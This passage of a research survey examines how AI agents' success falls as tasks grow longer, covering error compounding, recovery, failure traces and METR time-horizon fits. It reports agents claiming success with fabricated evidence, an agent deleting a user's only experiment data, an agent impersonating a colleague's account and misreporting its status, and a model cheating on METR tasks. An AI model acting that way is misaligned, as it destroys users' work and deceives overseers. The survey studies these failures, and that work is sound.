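| Every step is necessary | Some steps are redundant, or another route leads to the same result | Higher |
| No recovery | Tests and error messages reveal mistakes that the agent can undo | Higher |
| Independence | Some runs are more error-prone than others throughout | Higher at the same average rate |
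| Independence | An error at one step makes an error at another less likely | Lower at the same average rate |
| Constant rate | Later steps are harder, or a long context makes mistakes more likely | Lower |
| Constant rate | Later steps are routine once the agent has found the problem | Higher |

The formula also assumes that T correct steps are enough for a run to succeed. A time limit or a faulty grading program can fail a run with no wrong steps, which lowers the success rate.

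Whether the error rate stays constant seems to depend on how the system presents the steps. When Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the share would not have fallen below half until turn 69. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested models on individual moves of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, always from a correct position. The error rate remained stable as the number of disks, and so the length of the full solution, increased. Starting from a correct position removes the effect of earlier mistakes, so the two results are compatible.

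Recovery can have an enormous effect. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) excludes it by assuming that later tokens never undo an error, which is a poor description of an agent that can rerun its tests. Liu and colleagues analyse a system that checks each step and retries up to R times. If the check rejects an attempt with probability ρ and an accepted result is wrong with probability α, the chance of completing N steps correctly is at least

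[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N

In one hypothetical example, a check rejects half of all attempts, but only 0.02% of the results it accepts are wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the system completes 100 steps correctly at least 95.6% of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. This lower bound still falls exponentially with the number of steps, so retrying lowers the effective error rate without necessarily changing the exponential form of the decline. More retries cannot correct a mistake that the check has accepted.

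Many steps turned out to be unnecessary in *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested 19 models on workflows of up to 20 linked subtasks, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. Multiplying the success rates of the separate subtasks predicted that 41.4% of the 20-part workflows would succeed, but 74.4% did.

Part of this gap comes from the grading. Successful runs of the 20-part workflows typically made only about 14 tool calls, because the grader checked only the final result and the earlier subtasks that later ones depended on. Each separate subtask also required its own final answer in a set format, while a workflow required only one, so the product counts the risk of a badly formatted answer 20 times. This risk was considerable, since 77% of the failed workflow runs reached the correct final state and failed only when delivering the answer.

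Opposite departures from the baseline can also cancel out. If an agent's error rate rises from 1% to 3% over 100 steps but it repairs half of its mistakes, about 37% of runs succeed, the same share the baseline predicts for a constant 1% error rate. The results would differ at other lengths. After 50 steps, 69% of this agent's runs would have no unrepaired mistakes, compared with 61% for an agent with the constant rate.

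## When one mistake makes the next more likely, and when agents recover

After a mistake, an agent has to continue from a situation it may rarely have met in training, such as a half-broken repository or a plan based on a false belief. Researchers studied this problem in robots and game-playing programs trained to copy experts years before anyone built language model agents.

### The quadratic bound from imitation learning

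Imitation learning trains a program on recordings of an expert at work. A skilled driver stays in the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do at the edge of the road. A learner that drifts there is likely to make more mistakes.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the learner errs at rate e in the situations that the expert encounters, and each of T steps costs between 0 and 1. Then

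J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + eT²

where J is the expected total cost. The learner has T chances to make a first mistake, each with a probability of about e, and a first mistake can spoil up to T steps.

In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is wrong too. Step t is then wrong unless the learner has made no mistake so far, and the expected number of wrong steps is

Σ_{t=1}^{T} [1 − (1 − e)^t]

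With e = 1%, this gives:

| Steps | Chance of a flawless run | Wrong steps if errors are independent | Wrong steps if everything after the first mistake is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 82% | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 37 |
| 200 | 13% | 2 | 114 |

At 100 steps, the learner gets about 37 steps wrong instead of 1, but its chance of a flawless run is 37% either way. The two 37s match only because eT = 1. The quadratic growth is in the number of wrong steps and doesn't affect the success rate on tasks that a single mistake ruins.

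Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner attempts the task, the expert supplies the right action for each situation that the learner reached, and the learner trains on these answers together with all the earlier ones. This repeats for many rounds. If e now measures the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches, the bound becomes

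J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTe

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can repair any mistake within five steps, u is at most 5, so an error rate of 1% adds at most five wrong steps to a 100-step task. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a learner can often avoid quadratic growth with recordings alone. They analysed the logarithmic loss, the usual objective for training language models on text. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner is capable of copying the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. The gap between the learner's total score and the expert's then grows only in proportion to T. If the total score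 has a fixed limit, as with a pass-or-fail grade, the gap does not grow with T.

This result is compatible with the eT² bound because, for a given number of recorded runs, longer runs contain more examples, which lowers e. An agent presumably benefits less when its tasks are longer than the recorded runs it was trained on. Foster and colleagues also found that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert acts partly at random, unless mistakes are recoverable.

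Errors can grow much faster in robots. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially with task length when actions are continuous, even in a system where small disturbances die out by themselves. The proof covers learners that respond smoothly and deterministically. Committing to several actions at a time can avoid the problem. For discrete actions, including tokens, errors grow at most polynomially, so the exponential result does not apply to agents that issue tool calls.

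### Self-conditioning

Another reason language models repeat mistakes is that they learn to continue a text in a likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more. Sinha and colleagues tested this effect, the self-conditioning mentioned in the previous section, with their running-total task.

The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to reply with the updated running total, without writing out its reasoning. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn.

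The researchers scored a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An old mistake therefore did not automatically make later turns count as wrong, yet accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on. Under the same rule, a model that noticed an old mistake and restored the true total would be marked wrong for that turn.

The fall in accuracy could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, which is the effect of self-conditioning.

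Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but they were no better at handling errors in their history. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but their accuracy also dropped as the researchers inserted more mistakes into it.

Qwen3's thinking models, however, which reinforcement learning has trained to reason before they answer, had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not have this effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this may be because reinforcement learning rewards success instead of likely continuations, or because the models start afresh at each turn, without their earlier reasoning in the context. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which fits the second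 explanation.

Self-conditioning begins only after the first mistake, so it cannot explain why flawless runs became rare so quickly in this task. The growing length of the context seems the most likely cause.

To look for the effect in more realistic tasks, the researchers read annotated failures from three benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, for example because the agent kept reformulating the same useless search. These figures are rough because an agent may repeat an action either under the influence of its earlier attempts or because it cannot find a better one, and someone reading a failed run cannot tell which.

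### Whether newer models still do it

Thinking models' immunity to earlier errors in running totals does not seem to extend to every kind of error. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks with failed attempts at the same problem in context. Performance dropped by 10–20%, and the models' new errors tended to have a similar structure to the old ones. The results may differ because a model can copy more from a failed attempt at the same problem than from a list of old totals.

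*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested whether models resist bad context on problems they normally get right. It measured the rank correlation between a model's normal accuracy on a problem and its accuracy with its own earlier errors in the context. The correlation was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper concludes that errors can mislead even confident models. The higher correlations for Claude and Gemini suggest that their normal accuracy is still a useful predictor of their accuracy after errors, but a correlation does not show how far accuracy fell.

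All of these experiments predate the strongest models of late 2026. They used questions and puzzles, where a mistake leaves behind only text. An agent's mistakes can also change its environment, for example by deleting a file, and reasoning does not make a thinking model immune to such changes.

### Clusters of wrong steps in real runs

Studies of real agents show that wrong steps come in clusters. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,416 runs on software tasks from SWE-bench and command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which humans had labeled every step. They counted a step as wrong if it was a bad decision given what the agent knew at the time and it led away from a solution.

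| | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 5.3% | 58.1% |

This contrast alone does not prove that mistakes cause further mistakes. Suppose 12% of runs get 40% of their steps wrong at random, perhaps because the task is too hard for the model, while all other runs are flawless. The next step is then wrong 40% of the time after a wrong step and 3% of the time after a correct one. These are almost exactly the software figures, although no mistake here affects any other. The runs came from many models and tasks, so differences in error rate between runs surely account for part of the contrast. The injection experiment on running totals is better evidence of causation because the researchers chose the errors.

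Rahman and colleagues also had language models judge whether each mistake was new or a consequence of an earlier one. The share of mistakes judged new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Some decline is inevitable because later mistakes have more earlier ones that could have caused them.

Even if all the clustering were causal, its effect would be far smaller than in the worst case for imitation learning, where every step after the first mistake is wrong. If the chance of a wrong step depended only on whether the previous step was wrong, wrong steps on software tasks would come in streaks of 1.7 on average. A 100-step run would contain about five wrong steps, compared with three if mistakes had no after-effects and 69 in the worst case. The number of wrong steps would grow in proportion to the length of the run rather than to the square of the length.

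However, an agent can take a correct step after a wrong one without fixing the earlier mistake, for example by writing a good summary of a broken program. In 84% of the failed runs, the last step was correct by itself.

### Where errors enter and where they persist

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the course of failures in more detail in *Failure as a Process*. They studied 1,794 runs of seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench. For each of the 1,184 failed runs, a language model drafted annotations, and two people checked and corrected them. The annotations marked the decisive error, the first visible sign of trouble, and the point after which the agent never got back on course ("lock-in").

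The median failed run had 27 steps. Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and reached lock-in by about step 12. The first sign typically appeared around step 16. Within a single run, the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was only one step, but 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps after the error.

In the forking experiments by Shen and colleagues, the largest drop in the chance of success also tended to come early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents answering questions, and traced the failure to a median of 18% of the way through the run. A language model chose these points and no person checked them, although in 59% of the runs that had an earlier human label, the model's choice was within one step of it.

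In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 31% of decisive errors were false assumptions about the task or the environment, making these the most common kind. In one run, GPT-5's command to enter a repository failed without printing anything. The agent assumed the command had worked and built an entire website in the wrong directory. The problem came to light only at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work with the version-control program Git and got an error message.

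Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at step 6 of that run, but the agent had done nothing irreversible by then, and moving the files might still have fixed the problem at step 23. As they acknowledge, lock-in marks the point after which the agent did not recover, though recovery may still have been possible.

Errors can also persist in several places at once. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that had to ask a colleague in a simulated company, Alex Turner, where to find a repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The mistake remained in the company's user directory, in the misdirected message and in the agent's belief that it had asked Alex. The error stayed in one kind of state, such as the agent's plans and beliefs, in only 10 of the 95 failed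 runs. Typically, a false belief entered a plan, was passed to another agent in a message and then affected a tool call.

Some late failures don't result from an early mistake. An agent that forgets one of the user's requirements late in a task can fail even if every earlier step was right. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 variants and Claude models on web, operating-system, database and robot-simulation tasks. As the tasks got longer, planning errors and memory failures came to dominate.

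### How often agents notice and repair mistakes

Mistakes are common in successful runs, but most runs with a mistake fail. Rahman and colleagues found that agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. These percentages are shares of different groups, so they can't be compared directly. In the data of Zhao and colleagues, about 433 successful runs and all 1,184 failed runs contained an error. Agents therefore succeeded in about 27% of the runs with errors, which roughly agrees with the 30.5% that Rahman and colleagues found.

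Agents rarely notice their mistakes without help. In 38.5% of the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the agent never acknowledged its first mistake. When it did, an error message had usually prompted it. Agents noticed a mistake without such a prompt in only about one run in seven.

Agents often failed after noticing their first mistake, and sometimes succeeded without noticing it. On software tasks, they overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time. On command-line tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since software projects have tests that show whether an edit is right. This is plausible, but the two groups also differed in tasks, models and scaffolds, and the study did not compare the same tasks with and without tests.

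*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that 72% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error before the end, but in 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 of the 95 runs, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the faulty belief or state. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

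The 88% overstates how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the study included only failed runs. Agents that act on the evidence are more likely to succeed, so their runs are more likely to be excluded.

### Whether long runs end either well or badly derailed

In the worst case of imitation learning, every step after the first mistake is also wrong, so runs fall into two very different groups. With an error rate of 1% per step and 100 steps, 37% of runs contain no wrong steps and the rest contain 59 on average. Some agents fail this way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites Vending-Bench, a long simulation of a vending business, in which every model had runs that derailed, for example after misreading a delivery schedule or forgetting an order.

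Most of the other evidence is against such a clean division. Most of the successful runs contained errors, and about 43% of the failures that Rahman and colleagues examined had no single turning point. In the forking experiments, the chance of success fell over several steps in most of the failed runs. Pass-or-fail grading also hides partial success, because a run that completes 19 of 20 requirements gets the same grade as one that completes none.

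What happens after lock-in varies too. Zhao and colleagues sorted the failed runs by what the agent mostly did from then on:

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Median remaining steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stops or admits failure | 18% | 2 |
| Tries to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the result | 28% | 9 |
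| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 8 |

Runs that pass can also do harm. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The run still counted as solved. Their audit found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, three quarters of them irreversible.

Some runs that look derailed failed for reasons outside the agent. In 26 of 58 runs of one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter interrupted the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of these, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

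### Tests and checked intermediate results

Tests can stop a mistake from spreading, but only if the agent acts on the results. Zhao and colleagues found that successful and failed runs received error signals about equally often (74% and 72%). Before lock-in, agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. Errors in the failed runs may have been harder to interpret, so the gap does not show that a more responsive agent would have solved those tasks.

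When an agent spends a long time on a repair, that may be a useful warning that the repair will fail. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, and failed ones took 12. Zhao and colleagues recommend limiting the effort on any one repair, which would reduce wasted effort but also end some slow recoveries that would have succeeded.

Checking intermediate results has stronger experimental support, although only on artificial tasks. When Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's history with correct totals, the largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100. The Towers of Hanoi experiment in the previous section also started every move from a correct position, and the error rate stayed stable. In both cases the researchers knew the right intermediate value. A company's agent seldom has a known correct result to check against at step 40, but it can often check part of the state, such as which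 directory it is in.

Asking a model to check itself is less reliable. Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total before each new addition. This helped Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3's thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

### Cleaning the context

Removing old mistakes from the context keeps them from making new ones more likely. When Sinha and colleagues limited Gemma3-12B's context to its most recent turns, the model kept accurate totals for longer, and shorter windows worked better. The method suits this task unusually well because the model needs only the latest total, but an agent repairing software may need something it read 50 steps ago.

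Cheng and colleagues found that cleaning the context restored only part of the performance lost to failed attempts. Performance still suffered when the model was told that an attempt was wrong, and when its own verification succeeded. A scaffold that leaves a failed attempt in the context and adds a warning may therefore help less than its designers expect.

Returning the agent to an earlier state can undo changes to both files and context. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimates that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough for it to recover in 35 of its 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again. These judgements come from reading the records of the runs, and nobody reran the agents to test them.

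### Training agents to recover

DAgger trains a learner on its own mistakes, and an experiment with language models suggests that artificial mistakes are a poor substitute. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) inserted artificial errors into worked solutions and trained models to correct them. The models learned to correct these errors but not their own, even on toy tasks.

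Recordings of another agent can help if they are long enough to include its recoveries. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained Qwen3-8B on the runs of a stronger model and varied how much of each run they used. They then gave the trained agent eight attempts at each Terminal-Bench task:

| Training text per run | Successes | After recovering from a failure | Without that failure appearing |
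|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 78 | 61 | 17 |
| 8,000 | 97 | 72 | 25 |
| 12,000 | 111 | 82 | 29 |
| 16,000 | 110 | 83 | 27 |

Dang and colleagues read this as evidence that longer examples teach recovery, but longer examples seem to have made the agent better overall rather than better at recovery in particular. Successful runs without the failure also increased, and the share of successful runs that involved a recovery fell slightly, from 78% to 75%. Beyond 12,000 tokens there was no further gain, and the successful runs that involved a recovery lengthened from 12.6 to 15.1 steps on average.

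### Monitoring a run and choosing among several

A second model could watch a run and intervene before lock-in, but current monitors usually react too late. Zhao and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginnings of 600 runs and asked whether each was already locked in. 82% of its alarms were correct, but it caught only 18% of the locked-in runs. Adding the task's main requirements to the prompt raised the share it caught to 29%. At best, it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in.

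Finding the mistake afterwards is also difficult. Rahman and colleagues gave six strong models complete runs, and the best located the exact first mistake in only 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed command-line runs. Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model they trained on their labelled runs, did better.

They used Scout to choose the most promising of several complete runs of the same task. This raised the success rate by 8.4 percentage points to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, by 2.4 points to 78.0% on SWE-bench, and by 3.1 points to 53.2% on BixBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis. The method exploits the differences between runs by picking one in which the agent avoided the mistake or recovered from it, but it does not repair any run. It suits tasks where the user can throw away the failed attempts, such as patches to a copy of a repository. If every attempt sends an email or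 makes a payment, choosing the best one afterwards does not undo what the others did.

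## How success falls with task length, and what that can prove

Labelling every step of a run takes a lot of human work, so most evaluations record only whether the agent completed the task. Several researchers have tried to work out from these results alone whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. Nearly all of them use data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

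### METR's time horizon

METR gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks on which the agent has a 50% success rate. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

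According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human time for most tasks is the geometric mean of the successful human attempts, and the rest have estimates. METR launches six runs of each task and fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time:

P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. If β = 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, so the agent solves half of the tasks of length h, a third at 2h and a fifth at 4h. The 80% horizon is 4^(−1/β) times h, which is a quarter of h if β = 1.

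The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. By early 2026, it was becoming too long for METR's tasks to measure well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had only estimated the human times for many of them. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

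In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) and R&D World give the three results:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
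| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Its latest update appeared in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that take people far longer, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

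The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the spread between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the growth rate of the horizon is much better established than its value for any one model.

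### Ord's constant hazard

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for the same data:

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

On this view, an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. The 50% horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

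This is the independent-error baseline, with task length measured in minutes of human work instead of steps. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord considered this close enough to 32%, given how noisy the results were. But METR's curve gives exactly 25% if β = 1, so the comparison hardly favours a constant hazard. Ord judged that his curve fitted about as well as METR's with one parameter fewer, but he did not test this formally and recommended that someone do so.

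Human success fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, compared with a predicted 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's text gives 6.25%, apparently by mistake, since 12 hours is eight half-lives.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the graph may combine people of different ability.

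### Hamilton's declining hazard

Hamilton (2026) allowed the hazard to change during a task by fitting a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients survive:

P(t) = exp[−(t/s)^κ]

The scale s sets the overall level of risk, and the hazard at time t is proportional to t^(κ−1). The hazard is constant if κ = 1, rises if κ is above 1, as in a machine that wears out, and falls if κ is below 1. With κ = 0.6, the hazard at minute 60 is about a fifth of the hazard at minute 1.

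Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model he tested. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans, and it showed no clear relation to a model's size. Better models had a lower hazard throughout, but their hazard did not fall faster.

This changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant hazard. He did not rely on the fit, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model.

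The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon and an enormous one far from it. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the formulas give:

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 1.7 minutes | 6 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Success on four-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| Success on 16-hour tasks | 0.4% | 9% | 16% |

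We cannot tell from the available results which curve is right. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven. In the actual fits, the two curves differ even more at very high success rates than they do in this example. Ord puts the 99% horizon from the Weibull curve at a twentieth of the one from METR's curve, and calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not report them, because estimating them would take many more very short tasks.

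Both curves fall more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. We would expect them to fall faster if mistakes made further mistakes more likely and agents could not recover. But the evidence against that explanation depends on treating results from many different tasks as if they came from one.

### Why a mixture of tasks looks like a declining hazard

Suppose half the tasks at every length are familiar, with the agent having a half-life of eight hours on them, and half are unfamiliar, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The hazard is constant within each task.

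| Human time | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 0.4% | 42% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0% | 25% |

If the hazard were constant, a success rate of 74% at 15 minutes would drop to 9% at two hours. The overall rate at two hours is much higher than that, so the hazard seems to fall, as it did in the earlier example where some runs were more error-prone than others.

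A mixture can even reproduce METR's curve exactly. Let each task have its own constant hazard λ, and let the values of λ follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. Averaging the chance of success over tasks gives

P(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · h e^(−hλ) dλ = h / (h + t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

which is METR's formula with β = 1.

Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* extends this to every METR curve with β up to 1 and every Weibull curve with κ up to 1. Other mixtures can produce the same curves from hazards that change within tasks, so a measured curve with β = 0.8 is compatible with falling, constant or rising hazards. Only a β above 1 would be informative in this model, since it requires a rising hazard.

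In one simulation, tasks with constant but different hazards produced a fitted Weibull shape (κ) of 0.53, a little lower than Hamilton's estimates for leading models. Finding κ below 1 for every model is therefore weaker evidence of a falling hazard than it seems. The models all attempted the same varied collection of tasks, so differences in hazard between tasks would lower all of their estimates. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. The lower κ for humans may also come partly from pooling people of different ability.

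Tasks of similar length differ a great deal. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The agent's overall horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that, across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, difficulty for the models barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose steadily outside that range. Under a single constant hazard, a 30-minute task would carry 15 times the risk of a 2-minute one. A bend in the success curve can therefore come from how human minutes translate into difficulty for an AI, even if the agent's reliability doesn't change during a task.

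Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so the chance of success on a typical task of a given length is not the same as the average chance over all tasks of that length. A horizon can be based on either. In an analysis by Jonas Moss that Ruiqi Zhao cites, allowing for this variation changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

### What a second run of the same task adds

Two runs of one task face the same difficulty, so they contain information that a single run of each task does not. Ruiqi Zhao shows this with a model in which the chance of solving a task is

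p = exp[−Z (t/s)^k]

Z expresses how hard a task is for its length. It can vary between tasks in any way, but its distribution must be the same at every length. The shape parameter k describes how the hazard changes within a task, as κ does in the Weibull curve. However, k applies to each task separately, while Hamilton's κ describes all the tasks pooled together.

The single-run curve S(t) is the average of p over all tasks of length t. If two runs of a task are independent once we know the task, both succeed with probability

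p² = exp[−2Z (t/s)^k]

Since 2 = (2^(1/k))^k, we can move the 2 inside the inner brackets:

p² = exp[−Z (2^(1/k) · t/s)^k]

This is the chance that one run succeeds on a task of the same difficulty Z that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaging over tasks gives

pass^2(t) = S(2^(1/k) · t)

If we plot both curves against log₂ t, the pass^2 curve is the single-run curve shifted left by 1/k. The shift does not depend on the distribution of Z, so within the model we can read k from it however much the tasks differ.

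The reason is easiest to see with one-hour tasks. Two runs expose the agent to twice the risk of one run. How much longer a single task has to be to carry the same risk depends on how risky its later parts are:

| Hazard within a task | k | Two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a task of |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.5 | 4 hours |
| Constant | 1 | 2 hours |
| Rises | 2 | 1 hour 25 minutes |

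A rough calculation from METR's description of GPT-5 puts its pass^2 near the horizon at 42% or more (1/3 + 1/3 × 1/4), assuming that the agent solves the tasks with mixed results half the time on average. If the hazard were constant, pass^2 would equal the agent's success rate on tasks twice as long. On the curves that Ruiqi Zhao fitted to two releases of METR's data, that rate is 32% for one release and 37% for the other. A second success is therefore more common than a constant hazard allows, which in this model suggests that the hazard rises.

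The method's weakness is that anything that makes repeated runs agree will look like a rising hazard. If an agent either always or never solved each task, the two curves would coincide, and the model would give an infinitely large k. A server fault that ruins several runs at once would also make them agree.

### The reanalysis of METR's runs

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* applies this method to METR's two public releases. The older contains 41,629 runs of 170 tasks, and the newer contains 24,008 runs of 228 tasks. They share 155 tasks and some runs, so results from the newer release do not independently confirm those from the older one. The paper calls a model "frontier" if its horizon is at least 100 minutes. Five models in the older release and ten in the newer one meet this threshold. The newest of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, are well behind the best models of late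 2026.

In none of more than 600 combinations of model and analysis did the 95% interval for 1/k lie entirely above one, as it would if there were clear evidence of a declining hazard. For many frontier models, the interval lay entirely below one, which points to a rising hazard:

| Analysis | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks and all pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
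| Equal weight for every task | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Only tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | none possible | 0 of 6 |

In the main analysis, the estimate of 1/k for GPT-5 was 0.27 in the older release and 0.46 in the newer one, which would make k about 3.7 or 2.2. Even at k = 2.2, the hazard rises slightly faster than in proportion to the time already spent on the task.

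The last two rows are the weakest part of this evidence. When tasks with measured and estimated times are analyzed separately, no frontier model in the newer release has an interval below one. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also changed. Across all eligible models in that release, the median of 1/k was 0.66 for the full set, 0.78 for tasks with measured times and 0.98 for tasks with estimated times, although each median covers a slightly different set of models. Part of the apparent rise may therefore come from combining two kinds of tasks.

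The result also needs a number of assumptions, none of which METR's data can confirm:

| Assumption | Effect if it is false |
|---|---|
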